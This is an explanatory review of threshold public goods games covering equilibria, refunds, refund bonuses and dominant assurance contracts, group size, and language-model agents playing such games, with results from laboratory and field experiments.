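# How groups of AI agents behave in threshold public goods games

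## What a threshold game is and how groups fail at it

A public good, such as a streetlight or a flood wall, is something that everyone in a group can enjoy once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it. To study how groups pay for public goods, economists use public goods games, in which each player has some money and decides how much to put toward a shared benefit. In a *threshold* public goods game, the group gets the benefit only if contributions reach a fixed total, or if a fixed number of players contribute. If the group falls short of this threshold, also called the "provision point", it gets nothing. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) gives the example of housemates who want a television that costs £200. If they collect only £190, they can't buy it.

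Civic crowdfunding sites work this way. Someone posts a project with a target and a deadline, residents pledge money, and the site returns the pledges if they fall short. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) reports that only 44% of posted projects were funded. It lists three possible reasons for a failure: too few people valued the project, the people who valued it never heard of it, or they heard of it but left the paying to others. A laboratory game usually rules out the first two, since every player knows the rules and the good is worth more than it costs. That leaves free riding (giving little or nothing while hoping that others will meet the threshold) and a reason the paper doesn't list, which is that people willing to pay may doubt that enough others will.

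The better-known *linear* public goods game has no threshold. The experimenter multiplies the players' total contribution by some factor and divides the result equally among them. With five players and a factor of 2, each unit a player gives returns 0.4 units to every player, including the giver, regardless of what the others give. The giver therefore always loses 0.6 units for each unit given. A player who cares only about money keeps everything, but if all five do so, they miss the chance to double what they have.

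A threshold removes this steady exchange rate. Most units given toward a threshold good have no effect, because the total either stays short or would have been high enough anyway, but the one unit that brings the total up to the threshold provides the whole good. For this reason Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, replaced the per-unit return of the linear game with a "step return": the value of the good to the whole group, divided by the threshold. If the television is worth £60 to each of five housemates, the step return is 300/200, or 1.5.

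### One bad equilibrium and many good ones

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The linear game has one equilibrium, in which nobody gives. Threshold games have what Bolle and Spiller call a "plethora" of equilibria, and a small example shows why.

Suppose each of five players pays either 3 or nothing. If at least three of them pay, every player receives 10, including those who paid nothing. The group's total payoff depends on the number of payers as follows.

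| Players who pay | Total payoff, no refund | Total payoff, with refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 |

Without a refund, nobody paying is an equilibrium, because a player who starts paying alone loses 3 and changes nothing. Exactly three players paying is also an equilibrium, because each payer gets 7 and would get 0 by dropping out, while each of the other two gets 10 and would get 7 by paying. There are ten such equilibria, one for each way to pick three payers from five players. Each gives the group a total of 41, and they differ only in who pays. Four players paying is not an equilibrium, because any one of the four could stop and save 3.

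The same structure appears when players choose how much to give. Alberti and Cartwright describe two kinds of equilibrium. In one, contributions add up to exactly the threshold, and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. In the other, contributions fall so far short that no single player would find it worthwhile to close the gap. Everyone prefers the outcomes in which the group gets the good, but players disagree over who should pay, because each would most like the others to bear the cost.

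A refund, or money-back guarantee, returns contributions when the group misses the threshold. It leaves the bad Nash equilibria in place and can add more. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), the source of much of this theory, showed that when players do not randomise, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one. In the example, the refund adds five equilibria, in each of which one player pledges and the other four do not. The lone pledge is refunded, so the pledger has no reason to withdraw it, and no other single player can bring the count to three. The refund does make the bad equilibria easier to leave, because the first player to contribute loses 3 without it and nothing with it.

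The table also shows three ways a group can miss the best total of 41. If nobody pays, the group gets 0. If only two pay, they fall one short of the threshold and the total is −6, the worst in the table. If one or two more pay than are needed, the total is 38 or 35. Having one payer too few costs the group 47, compared with 3 for one too many. A sensible group would therefore want a spare payer, but no equilibrium includes one, because each payer would then do better by not paying.

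### When it pays to contribute

Players who must decide at the same time do not know what the others will do, so whether contributing is worthwhile depends on how likely they think others are to contribute. In what follows, n is the number of players, M is the number of contributors the good requires, c is the cost of contributing, v is the value of success to each player, and K is the number of *other* players who contribute.

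A player who contributes without a refund gets v if at least M − 1 others do so, and is out c in any case. A player who stays out gets v if at least M others contribute. Subtracting the one from the other leaves only the case in which exactly M − 1 others contribute, where the player is *pivotal*: this player's own contribution decides whether the group succeeds. So contributing pays if

v × P(K = M − 1) ≥ c.

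With a refund, the contributor loses c only when the group succeeds, which for a contributor means whenever at least M − 1 others contribute. The condition becomes

v × P(K = M − 1) ≥ c × P(K ≥ M − 1).

The left side is the same in both. The refund only reduces the cost on the right, by a lot when success is unlikely and by very little when success is nearly certain.

With the example's numbers (n = 5, M = 3, v = 10, c = 3), suppose each of the other four players contributes independently with the same probability.

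| Chance that each other player contributes | Expected gain from being pivotal | Cost without refund | Expected cost with refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 3 | 2.92 |

If each of the other players contributes with probability 0.5, contributing is worthwhile with or without the refund. At 0.2, it is worthwhile only with the refund, because the group will probably miss the threshold and the player will get the pledge back. At 0.8, the refund barely helps, because three or four of the others will probably contribute and the group would then succeed without the player's contribution of 3.

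These two separate reasons to hold back are usually called fear and greed. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) describe fear as the fear of being "suckered", or losing one's contribution to an effort that fails, and greed as the wish to ride free on an effort that succeeds. (Fear has other senses in this literature. Kurzban (2001) distinguishes the fear of wasting one's money from a reluctance to give more than others do, which a refund does not address if the group succeeds.) Dawes and colleagues expected a money-back guarantee to undermine itself. If players believe the guarantee will persuade others to contribute, their expectations shift from the top row of the table toward the bottom row, where staying out earns more. In their experiments, the guarantee did no better than having no guarantee.

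They also tested the reverse remedy, in which contributors get no refund but everyone must pay if the group succeeds. This rule removes greed as a reason not to contribute, but not fear. The expected extra cost of volunteering is now c × P(K ≤ M − 1), which is 2.92 when the others contribute with probability 0.2 and 0.54 when they contribute with probability 0.8. So enforced sharing works on players who expect the others to contribute, while a refund works on players who doubt that they will.

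A player's best decision depends on what they expect the others to do, and the example used the simplest expectation. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, worked out the best decision for a game of this type under three assumptions about what a player expects. The two conditions above hold for any beliefs about K, but the figures in the table hold only if the others decide independently.

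### Tipping points and group size

If players cannot agree on who will contribute, they may all end up contributing with the same probability. This is an equilibrium only if each player is indifferent between contributing and not contributing. In the example without a refund, this happens at two probabilities, about 0.34 and about 0.66. Between them, a player does better by contributing, so participation would tend to rise toward 0.66. The lower probability is a tipping point. If players start out expecting others to contribute with a probability below it, each does better by not contributing, and participation falls to zero.

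With the refund, the tipping point disappears. Contributing is worthwhile whenever the chance that each of the others will contribute is above zero and below about 0.69. The resting point rises only from 0.66 to 0.69, and the group's chance of success there from 78% to 83%. This fits a general result of Palfrey and Rosenthal that every equilibrium of this randomising kind without a refund has a counterpart with a refund and more expected contributors. In this example, though, the refund matters far more for getting a group started than for how well it does afterwards. Even the good resting point falls well short of what is possible. Without a refund, the five players can expect a total of about 29 there, compared with 41 if three of them contributed reliably.

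When the threshold stays fixed, each added player lowers both the chance of success and every member's expected payoff. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) prove this in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* for the best equilibrium in which all players behave alike, provided that the good requires more than one contributor and there is no refund. In a larger group, each player has more potential substitutes and so contributes less often, which outweighs the effect of having more players. In the example, where three contributors are needed, the chance of success drops from 78% in a group of five to about 43% in a group of eleven. From twelve players on, the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is the one where nobody contributes. If contributing cost less than about 27% of the benefit, instead of 30%, the chance of success would still decline with group size but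 would never reach zero.

It is unclear how widely this result applies. The proof assumes that players have no way to settle who will contribute and who won't. People who can talk or who meet repeatedly do have ways to settle this, as Nöldeke and Peña note for repeated play. In many real cases, the threshold also grows with the group.

### Why theory expected success

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) presents a more hopeful theory. In its model, neighbours who want a streetlight can pledge any amount and get their pledges back if the total falls short. In the smallest example, the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Both pledging nothing is a Nash equilibrium, since either neighbour alone would have to pay 1 for something worth 0.6.

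But a little more reasoning rules out pledging zero. Pledging more than 0.6 can never be better than pledging less, so each neighbour can count on the other not to do it. A pledge below 0.4 is then sure to fail, while a pledge of 0.4 or slightly more may succeed and is refunded if it does not. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that if players discard strategies that can never do better than an alternative, and allow for small mistakes by others, every remaining equilibrium provides the good. Their result holds for any number of players whose combined valuation exceeds the cost.

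Groups of people do much worse than that. Their typical success rate in threshold games is 40 to 60%, as Alberti and Cartwright report from an earlier survey of the experiments. Disagreement over who pays seems a more likely reason than the theorem's assumption that every player knows what the good is worth to every other player. Bagnoli and Lipman call that assumption very strong, but laboratory games with identical players largely satisfy it, and groups still fail in them. In the streetlight example, the theorem rules out zero contributions but allows pledges of 0.4 and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and everything between, and it gives no basis for choosing among them. If both neighbours hope to pay the smaller share and pledge 0.4, the total is only 0.8 and they don't get the streetlight.

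### Relatives: the volunteer's dilemma, the stag hunt and the collective-risk game

Bolle and Spiller place two well-known games at the ends of the all-or-nothing family. When one contributor is enough (M = 1), the game is the *volunteer's dilemma*. A single contribution always succeeds, so players have no fear of wasting theirs. A refund would never be due, so the two conditions above coincide. When everyone must contribute (M = n), the game is a *stag hunt*. Nobody can free-ride, because the effort fails if anyone holds back. The only remaining deterrent is the fear of wasting a contribution, and a refund removes it, because a contributor either gets the good for less than it is worth or gets the money back. Without a refund, at the prices in the example, each of five players would need to think every other player at least 74% likely to contribute for contributing to be worthwhile.

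The stag hunt is named after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), quoted in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Hunters can take a deer only if each stays at his post, but a passing hare tempts one of them away. A stag hunt is a game in which joining gives the highest payoff if enough others join and the lowest if they do not, while staying out gives a safe payoff. In the two-player version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both take the hare. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only if a player thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A "risky" variant, with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and 4 in the same order, raises the required probability to three-quarters. Both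 hunting the stag and both taking the hare are equilibria, and in neither does a player want to exploit the other.

Between these extremes, fear and greed operate together, and Alberti and Cartwright found some evidence that groups do worst there. They had 120 students at the University of Kent play in groups of five for 25 rounds, with refunds, and varied how much money each player started with. Groups succeeded more often when players had so little that nearly everyone had to give most of it, and when they had so much that a few could cover the cost. In between, free riding was both tempting and possible. The evidence is thin, with only four or five groups for each set of parameters, but it fits the incentives.

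In the *collective-risk game*, players pay to prevent a shared loss rather than to produce a shared gain, as *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* describes it. Players start with equal sums and pay into a common account over several rounds, seeing after each round what the others paid. If the account reaches its target, they keep whatever they have left. If it does not, then with a stated probability they all lose everything they kept. Nobody gets a refund, so falling just short is again the costliest mistake. When Milinski and colleagues first ran the game with people, most groups missed the target by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. Unlike in the five-player example, a group can also lose by paying to avert a disaster so unlikely that its members would have done better to keep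 their money and take the chance. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a separate kind of loss, alongside missing the target and overpaying.

### Language models as players

In these experiments, an LLM agent is a large language model that receives the rules and history of a game as text and returns a move or a strategy. Huynh and colleagues, for instance, send a separate prompt for each of six seats in every round. Each prompt contains the rules and the full record of what every seat has contributed, and a program reads the new contribution from the last line of the reply. When the same model fills every seat, the game is called *self-play*. Self-play is common and easy to run, but it can hide how an agent makes its decisions. Huynh and colleagues point out that copies of an agent that weighs the stakes can produce the same record as copies of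 an agent that follows a fixed rule.

Copies of the same model also fit badly with the assumption that players decide independently. If five copies read nearly the same prompt and respond in nearly the same way, the number of contributors will tend to be close to zero or close to five. This helps when the good needs all five to contribute. But if it needs only three, the best outcome requires identical agents to act differently, and for that they need different prompts, some randomness or a way to communicate.

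Players who cannot talk may still coordinate if one solution stands out. Thomas Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his argument that people often settle on outcomes that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. Schelling asked pairs of people to write down, without conferring, how much of $100 they each claimed. Both would get nothing if their claims totalled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 wrote $50. In a threshold game where players choose their amounts, the obvious candidate is the fair share, which is the threshold divided equally among the players. It is one of a great many equilibria, but it treats everyone alike and needs no discussion. Players in the five-player example cannot choose a fair share, because each contributes either 3 or nothing and three contributions are enough.

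The fair share may be so obvious to language models that it causes problems for experimenters. Huynh and colleagues warn that a prompt that gives a group target and a fixed number of rounds nearly spells out the division. An agent that only carries out that division will look cooperative on the usual measures.

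## Refunds, rebates and bonuses in experiments with people

In theory, a refund helps players who doubt that others will contribute and does little for players who expect others to contribute. Experimenters have tested refunds since the 1980s, mostly on students playing for small sums. In most experiments, refunds raised contributions, but groups that give more can still miss the threshold.

### A refund or enforced sharing

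Dawes and colleagues gave each of seven people $5, which they could contribute or keep. If enough of them contributed, all seven received $10, so a contributor to a successful effort ended with $10 and a free rider with $15. In this basic game, 51% contributed when the threshold was three contributors and 64% when it was five. If people decided independently at those rates, a group would succeed about 79% of the time with a threshold of three and 51% with a threshold of five. The higher threshold raised the contribution rate, but not by enough to offset the two extra contributors required.

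A money-back guarantee made no significant difference across three replications, although List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) note in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* that the estimated effect was positive. Enforced sharing did raise contributions significantly, but whoever runs the scheme must be able to collect from people who chose not to contribute.

The prices in this game may explain why the refund had so little effect. Contributing cost half of what success was worth, compared with 30% in the earlier five-player example. Suppose a player cares only about money and thinks that each of the other six will contribute independently with the same probability. Without a refund, contributing isn't worthwhile at any probability. With a refund, it pays only if the probability is below about 34% when the good needs three contributors, or below about 66% when it needs five.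 About half the players contributed when the good needed three, so anyone who guessed this correctly would have earned more on average by keeping the $5, with or without a refund. When the good needed five, a refund would have made contributing the better choice by about 13 cents.

Since most people contributed anyway, they either cared about more than money or varied more in their expectations than this calculation assumes. Dawes and colleagues asked players what they expected others to do, and found some support for the idea that a guarantee undermines itself. They concluded that players' motives also had to be part of the explanation.

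### Threshold height and the value of success

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether a higher threshold makes groups fail more often. Suleiman and Rapoport (1992) gave each of five players 5 tokens and paid each player 10 if the group succeeded. When they raised the threshold from 10 tokens to 20, players increased their contributions from 53% to 73% of their tokens, but the success rate fell from 85% to 39%. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) used groups of four and thresholds of 108, 216 and 248. Without a refund, raising the threshold made no apparent difference in the later rounds. With a refund, groups did much better at the middle threshold and especially at the highest one.

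In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) attributed the conflict between Suleiman and Rapoport's results and those of Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker to differences in what players stood to gain. Suleiman and Rapoport kept the reward fixed, so the profit for a player who contributed a fair share fell from 8 tokens at the lowest threshold to 6 at the highest. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker increased the reward with the threshold, so this profit rose from 5.4 at the lowest threshold to 12.4 at the highest.

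To separate the two influences, Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 groups of ten students, most of them for 25 rounds. Each player had 10 tokens at the start of each round. The threshold was 25, 50 or 75 tokens, and the experimenters also varied the reward, the refund, and whether players could give any amount or had to give all or nothing. The table lists the number of successes separately for each group that played 25 rounds with a threshold of 50 and could give any amount.

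| Reward per player | Step return | Successes in 25 rounds, no refund | Successes in 25 rounds, with refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0 | 7 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 2, 1, 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 9, 1 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 | 1, 11 | 15 |
| 40 | 8 | 9, 15 | not run |

A single row of this table is weak evidence, because groups in identical conditions differed so much. Of the two groups with a reward of 30 and no refund, one succeeded 11 times and the other only once. In the less successful group, two of the ten players gave almost nothing throughout. The pattern across all the groups is stronger evidence. Cadsby and Maynes estimate that a refund added about 1.7 successes in the last five rounds when the threshold was 50 and about 1.8 when it was 75. They detected no effect at a threshold of 25.

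Refunds raised contributions more than they improved success. At the lowest reward in the table, one group without a refund gave 39 tokens a round at the start and 0.3 by the end. The group with a refund went from 45.5 to 49.2, still just under the threshold. The contrast between contributions and success was greater when the threshold was 75 and the reward was 10. Two groups with refunds averaged 72 and 67 tokens a round but succeeded only two and three times, respectively. The matching group without a refund also succeeded twice, though it had nearly stopped contributing by the end.

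Cadsby and Maynes attribute this to how players react when someone cuts back. With or without a refund, some players try to give a little less. Without a refund, the others then risk losing their money and stop contributing. With a refund, they can keep trying at no cost, so the total stays near the threshold and the group often fails by a few tokens.

Letting people give any amount also helped, apparently because it made the fair share possible. In the groups that finished closer to the threshold than to zero, 45% of players gave exactly the fair share in the first round. This fell to 24% in the last five rounds as players adjusted to one another, and no group ever had all ten members giving it. Groups whose contributions totaled exactly the threshold often didn't stay there, presumably because some members wanted others to give more.

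The step return combines the reward and the height of the threshold in one number. Croson and Marks compared earlier experiments, then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. Contributions rose with the step return, much as they do with the return per unit in a linear game.

Their result complicates Cadsby and Maynes's finding that, without a refund, higher thresholds led to fewer successes. Cadsby and Maynes held a fair-share payer's profit constant across thresholds, so the step return fell as the threshold rose. At a profit of 2.5 tokens, for example, the step return is 2 for a threshold of 25, 1.5 for a threshold of 50 and 1.33 for a threshold of 75. Players facing a high threshold therefore had more to lose and also got less for each token. In the experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, the step return was 1.2 at all three thresholds, and without a refund the threshold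 didn't seem to matter. Perhaps high thresholds reduce success mainly by lowering the step return, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

### Money above the threshold

A group can also contribute more than the threshold. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) tested three ways to handle the excess. Groups of five played 25 rounds, with four groups under each rule. Each player had 55 tokens a round, the threshold was 125 tokens, and success was worth 50 tokens to each player, for a step return of 2. Under all three rules, players got their contributions back if the group fell short.

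Under the first rule, the excess was lost. Under the second, contributors got it back in proportion to what they had given. Under the third, it went toward more of the public good, so that each extra token returned 0.4 tokens to every player.

| What happens to the excess | Success rate | Rounds with exactly 125 | Average total | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | 63% | 34% | 124.5 | 4.0 |
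| Returned in proportion | 59% | 7% | 124.9 | 12.7 |
| Spent on more of the good | 69% | 3% | 138.2 | 25.9 |

Groups gave the most when the excess bought more of the good, averaging 13 tokens above the threshold, but they still failed in 31% of rounds because their totals varied too widely. An extra token cost the giver only 0.6 tokens under this rule, so some players gave a lot. Marks and Croson suggest that others responded by giving very little in later rounds. When the excess was lost, overpaying was expensive, and players gave exactly the fair share of 25 tokens about half the time, compared with 28% of the time when the excess was returned in proportion and 7% when it bought more of the good.

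The differences in success rate are small enough to be due to chance, especially with four groups per rule. *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2021) credits rebates with raising the success rate and cites this experiment among others, but the experiment shows only that one of the rules raised contributions. An organiser who wants money for the project and its extensions would do best to spend the excess on more of the good. If the organiser only needs to meet a fixed target, a smaller but steadier total works about as well.

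The rebate rule may also explain why two earlier experiments with refunds had different results. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) discarded any contributions above the threshold, and their groups of five contributed exactly the threshold amount 54% of the time. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker let the excess buy more of the good, and at the middle threshold their groups contributed exactly that amount 3% of the time.

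### Paying contributors when the group fails

A refund gives someone who is certain that the group will fail no reason to contribute, because they end up with the same money whether or not they pledge. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed paying such people to pledge. In a *dominant assurance contract*, an entrepreneur promises to produce the good if enough people agree to pay. If too few agree, the entrepreneur returns the money of those who did and adds a *refund bonus*.

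*Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok's essay in Cato Unbound, illustrates the dominant assurance contract with a good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each of them $80. Suppose the contract needs all ten people in a group to sign. If any of the other nine refuses, the project fails whatever the tenth person does, and the tenth person earns the bonus by signing. If the other nine all sign, the tenth person gets a $100 good for $80 by signing and gets nothing by refusing. Signing is better in both cases, which is why the contract is called "dominant".

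This argument works so neatly because the contract needs everyone. If it needs only some people, the others can still free ride. In the notation used earlier, with b for the bonus, contributing pays if

v × P(K = M − 1) + b × P(K < M − 1) ≥ c × P(K ≥ M − 1).

The new term is the bonus times the chance that the group fails even with this player's contribution. Suppose the bonus is 1 in the five-player example. If nobody has pledged, any player gains 1 by pledging, and so does a second player. Once two have pledged, a third can contribute 3 and get something worth 10. With an ordinary refund, the first two would gain nothing by pledging.

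The bonus does little to counter greed, however. If each of the other players contributes with probability 0.8, the bonus adds only about 0.03 to the expected gain from contributing, which is 1.54 without it, while the expected cost is 2.92. A player who trusts the others to contribute therefore still does better by not contributing.

Zubrickas (2014) adapted the bonus to goods for which people can pledge any amount, by making it a percentage of the pledge. With a 20% bonus, someone who pledges 30 to a failed project gets back 36. If a project is certain to fail, everyone can therefore earn more by pledging more, and the total rises until failure is no longer certain.

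According to Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Zubrickas also showed that setting the bonus at the right percentage of each pledge can leave only one equilibrium. When pledges add up to exactly the threshold, any player can make the project fail by pledging slightly less, and will want to if the bonus is worth more than that player's profit from success. A higher bonus therefore rules out more of the uneven divisions of the cost. If the good is worth 600 to the group and costs 300, a 100% bonus leaves only the division in which each player pays half of what the good is worth to them. The sponsor would then owe almost 300 if the project just missed its target. A 20% bonus is much cheaper, but it leaves many divisions possible, because players can pay up to 83% of what the good is worth to them and still prefer success.

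The first laboratory test of refund bonuses, by Cason and Zubrickas in 2017, used a game without the running tally and deadline of a real fundraising campaign. Cato Unbound reports that the bonuses increased the provision of public goods, but Li and colleagues see no strong support in the experiment for the idea that bonuses generally work better than an ordinary refund.

Cason and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to a crowdfunding site. Ten students had two minutes to pledge toward a project with a target of 300 experimental dollars. Each privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, so on average it was worth 600 to the group. They could pledge as often as they liked and see the running total, but they could not take a pledge back. Every project offered a refund. Some added a 20% bonus on all pledges, and others paid the bonus only on pledges made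 in the first minute.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus at any time | 20% bonus in first minute only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average total at halfway | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Share of projects that became pivotal | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time when they did | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |

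A project "became pivotal" once a single player could profitably pay the whole remaining amount. The bonus mainly helped projects reach that point. Of the projects that reached it, groups funded about two-thirds of those with no bonus, about two-thirds of those with a bonus at any time, and three-quarters of those with the early bonus. The bonus also drew in people who would otherwise have given nothing. In failed projects, 22% of players pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with about 8% when there was one.

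The experiment could exaggerate these gains because players always saw two projects side by side with different rules, so every project without a bonus competed with one that offered a bonus. Players may have moved some of their pledges from one to the other. Cason and colleagues accounted for the rival project in their statistical analysis and usually found no effect from it, but they never ran a pair in which neither project had a bonus. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post, Tabarrok writes of bonuses in laboratory tests that "they work!" That seems right for this design, though the size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests.

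### Why people wait until the deadline

In theory, waiting to pledge does no harm when there are refunds. Cason and colleagues proved that, without a bonus, every equilibrium with some chance of success has the same chance, whether people pledge early or late, as long as players look only at the amount still needed and not at how the group got there. But in their experiments with students, groups without a bonus rarely caught up after a slow start. The researchers think that players took the slow start as a sign of free riding and held back.

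When a bonus is available at any time, players have much less reason to give up, but they can still gain by waiting. Each would like someone else to close the gap, since every pledge reduces what the others need to contribute. A pledge in the last second earns the same bonus as one in the first, and the prospect of a bonus makes failure less costly. Pledges therefore came in a rush during the final seconds, and some groups misjudged how much was still to come. Groups succeeded less often as sessions went on, which Cason and colleagues attributed to players increasingly waiting until the final seconds.

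Limiting the bonus to pledges made in the first minute gave people a reason to start, and they kept pledging after it expired. The success rate was higher than with a bonus at any time, but that difference could be chance. The limit more clearly saved the sponsor money. At the average amounts pledged, a failed project cost the sponsor about 54 in bonuses when every pledge qualified and about 40 when only early ones did. Successful projects cost nothing, so the averages over all projects launched were roughly 21 and 13, respectively. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk on the subject, says that sponsors pay bonuses about 33% of the time, although in theory they never have to.

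A bonus can also guide how much people pledge. Li and colleagues tested a fixed "assurance payment", which people receive if the project fails and they pledged at least the amount of the payment. If the payment is $10, someone who pledged $10 or more gets the pledge back plus $10, while someone who pledged $9 gets back only the $9. Players could fund several units of a good, which is harder to coordinate than funding a single unit. The payment raised the chance of success and the group's total gain, especially when the payment was medium-sized and the good was worth clearly more than it cost. Li and colleagues think it worked largely as a focal point, because it gave players who valued the good at more than the payment an obvious amount to pledge.

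In all these games, the good was worth having and players knew its value to them. Real donors may be less sure. They can then learn something about a project from the offer of a bonus, because a sponsor who expects the fundraising to fail would also expect to pay the bonus. *Threshold Implementation with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets* describes a laboratory experiment in which good projects got funded more often when entrepreneurs could choose whether to offer a bonus. The signal was imperfect because entrepreneurs with poor projects could offer bonuses too.

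### When failed contributions still do some good

Most of these experiments assume that, without a refund, money given to a failed effort is wasted, but charities can usually find another use for it. List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in Florida, asking for help to buy computers for a new university research centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to fund one $3,000 computer. Depending on the group, the letters said the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Half of the letters promised a refund if the group fell short, and the other half said the centre would then spend the money on its other expenses.

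The letters with a refund brought in 21% more than the letters without one. People gave larger amounts, but no more of them gave. With or without a refund, the groups told that 67% of the money was already in place reached their target and paid for their computers, and the other four groups missed theirs. After returning donations to the two refund groups that missed their targets, the centre had $1,775 from the letters with a refund and $2,492 from those without. Announcing more money in advance had a much larger effect. Total donations rose from $581 when 10% was announced to $3,260 when 67% was announced.

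List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that the refund had only a modest effect because donors knew their money would do some good whether or not the threshold was met. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, studied a similar laboratory game, in which contributions earned a linear return even if the group missed the threshold, and meeting it added a further return. Almost all groups met the threshold, and automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly.

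The linear return could explain this in two ways. First, contributors lose less when an effort fails than they would in a pure threshold game, so a refund offers them less protection. Second, a refund that cancels the linear returns destroys value that the group would otherwise have kept. In the linear game described earlier, five players each receive 0.4 units for every unit contributed. A player who gives 3 units to a failed effort gets 1.2 back and loses 1.8, while the other four gain 4.8 between them. A refund that cancels these returns would save the contributor 1.8 and take 4.8 from the others.

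The other explanation is that linear returns make contributing cheaper whether or not the group succeeds, so groups reach the threshold more easily and seldom need a refund. That would match Cadsby and Maynes's finding that a refund made no detectable difference at their lowest threshold. An experiment that kept the linear return but made the threshold much harder to reach would show which explanation matters more.

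The average effect may also be small because players reacted in opposite ways. Risk-averse players gave less overall, but when a refund was possible, more risk-tolerant players cut their contributions relative to risk-averse ones. Jacobson and Spraggon also let contributors decide after a failure whether to take their money back, which worked relatively poorly. This option may have given players another way to free ride, since a player who withdraws can still collect the linear return on whatever the others leave in.

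## Group size and communication in experiments with people

Refunds and bonuses change what a player stands to lose, but they do less to reduce a player's uncertainty about what the others will do. That uncertainty tends to grow with the number of players and shrink if they can talk.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how group size affects cooperation. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) describes a debate in which some hold that larger groups cooperate less, some that they cooperate more, and some that cooperation peaks at an intermediate size. At least part of the disagreement may come from studies making different changes, because adding players usually alters something else as well.

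### What changes when a group grows

Suppose five players face a threshold of 15 tokens for a good worth 9 tokens to each, and then five more players join.

| Group | Threshold | Worth to each player | Fair share | Step return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five players | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten players, same threshold | 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Ten players, threshold grows in proportion | 30 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
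| Ten players, threshold grows, total benefit stays the same | 30 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

If a group doubles in size and the threshold stays at 15, each member can contribute half as much. This should make success easier unless everyone relies on others to contribute, as in Nöldeke and Peña's all-or-nothing game.

If the threshold grows in proportion to the group, the fair share and the step return stay the same, but each player is less likely to be pivotal. In the earlier game, contributing costs 3, success is worth 10 and three of five players must contribute. Without a refund, contributing pays only if the chance of being pivotal is at least 30%. If the others all contribute independently with the same probability, that chance is at most 37.5% in the group of five, about 26% when six of ten must contribute and about 18% when twelve of twenty must. So in the group of ten, a player who cares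 only about money and can't tell who will contribute earns more on average by keeping the 3, whatever the others' probability of contributing.

A flood wall protects each house equally well however many houses stand behind it, but each player's share of a fixed cash prize shrinks as the group grows. In linear games, groups of up to 100 people have given about as much as small groups, but small changes in the return per token strongly affected how much they gave. An experiment that lets each player's benefit shrink as the group grows therefore tests the effect of a lower return along with that of a larger group.

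### Groups of three, seven and eleven

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 students in Kunming, China, played a ten-round collective-risk game in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each player could invest 0, 2 or 4 units a round. A group reached its target if its members averaged 2 units a round, so the fair share was the same for every group size. A group that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything its members had kept. In half of the groups, players could also answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds and see one another's answers.

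| Group size | Target | Success without messages | Success with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | 140 | over 30% | over 60% |
| 11 | 220 | around 10% | around 20% |

Each figure comes from only 8 to 11 groups, so the difference in the last row amounts to about one group. But two replications, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates.

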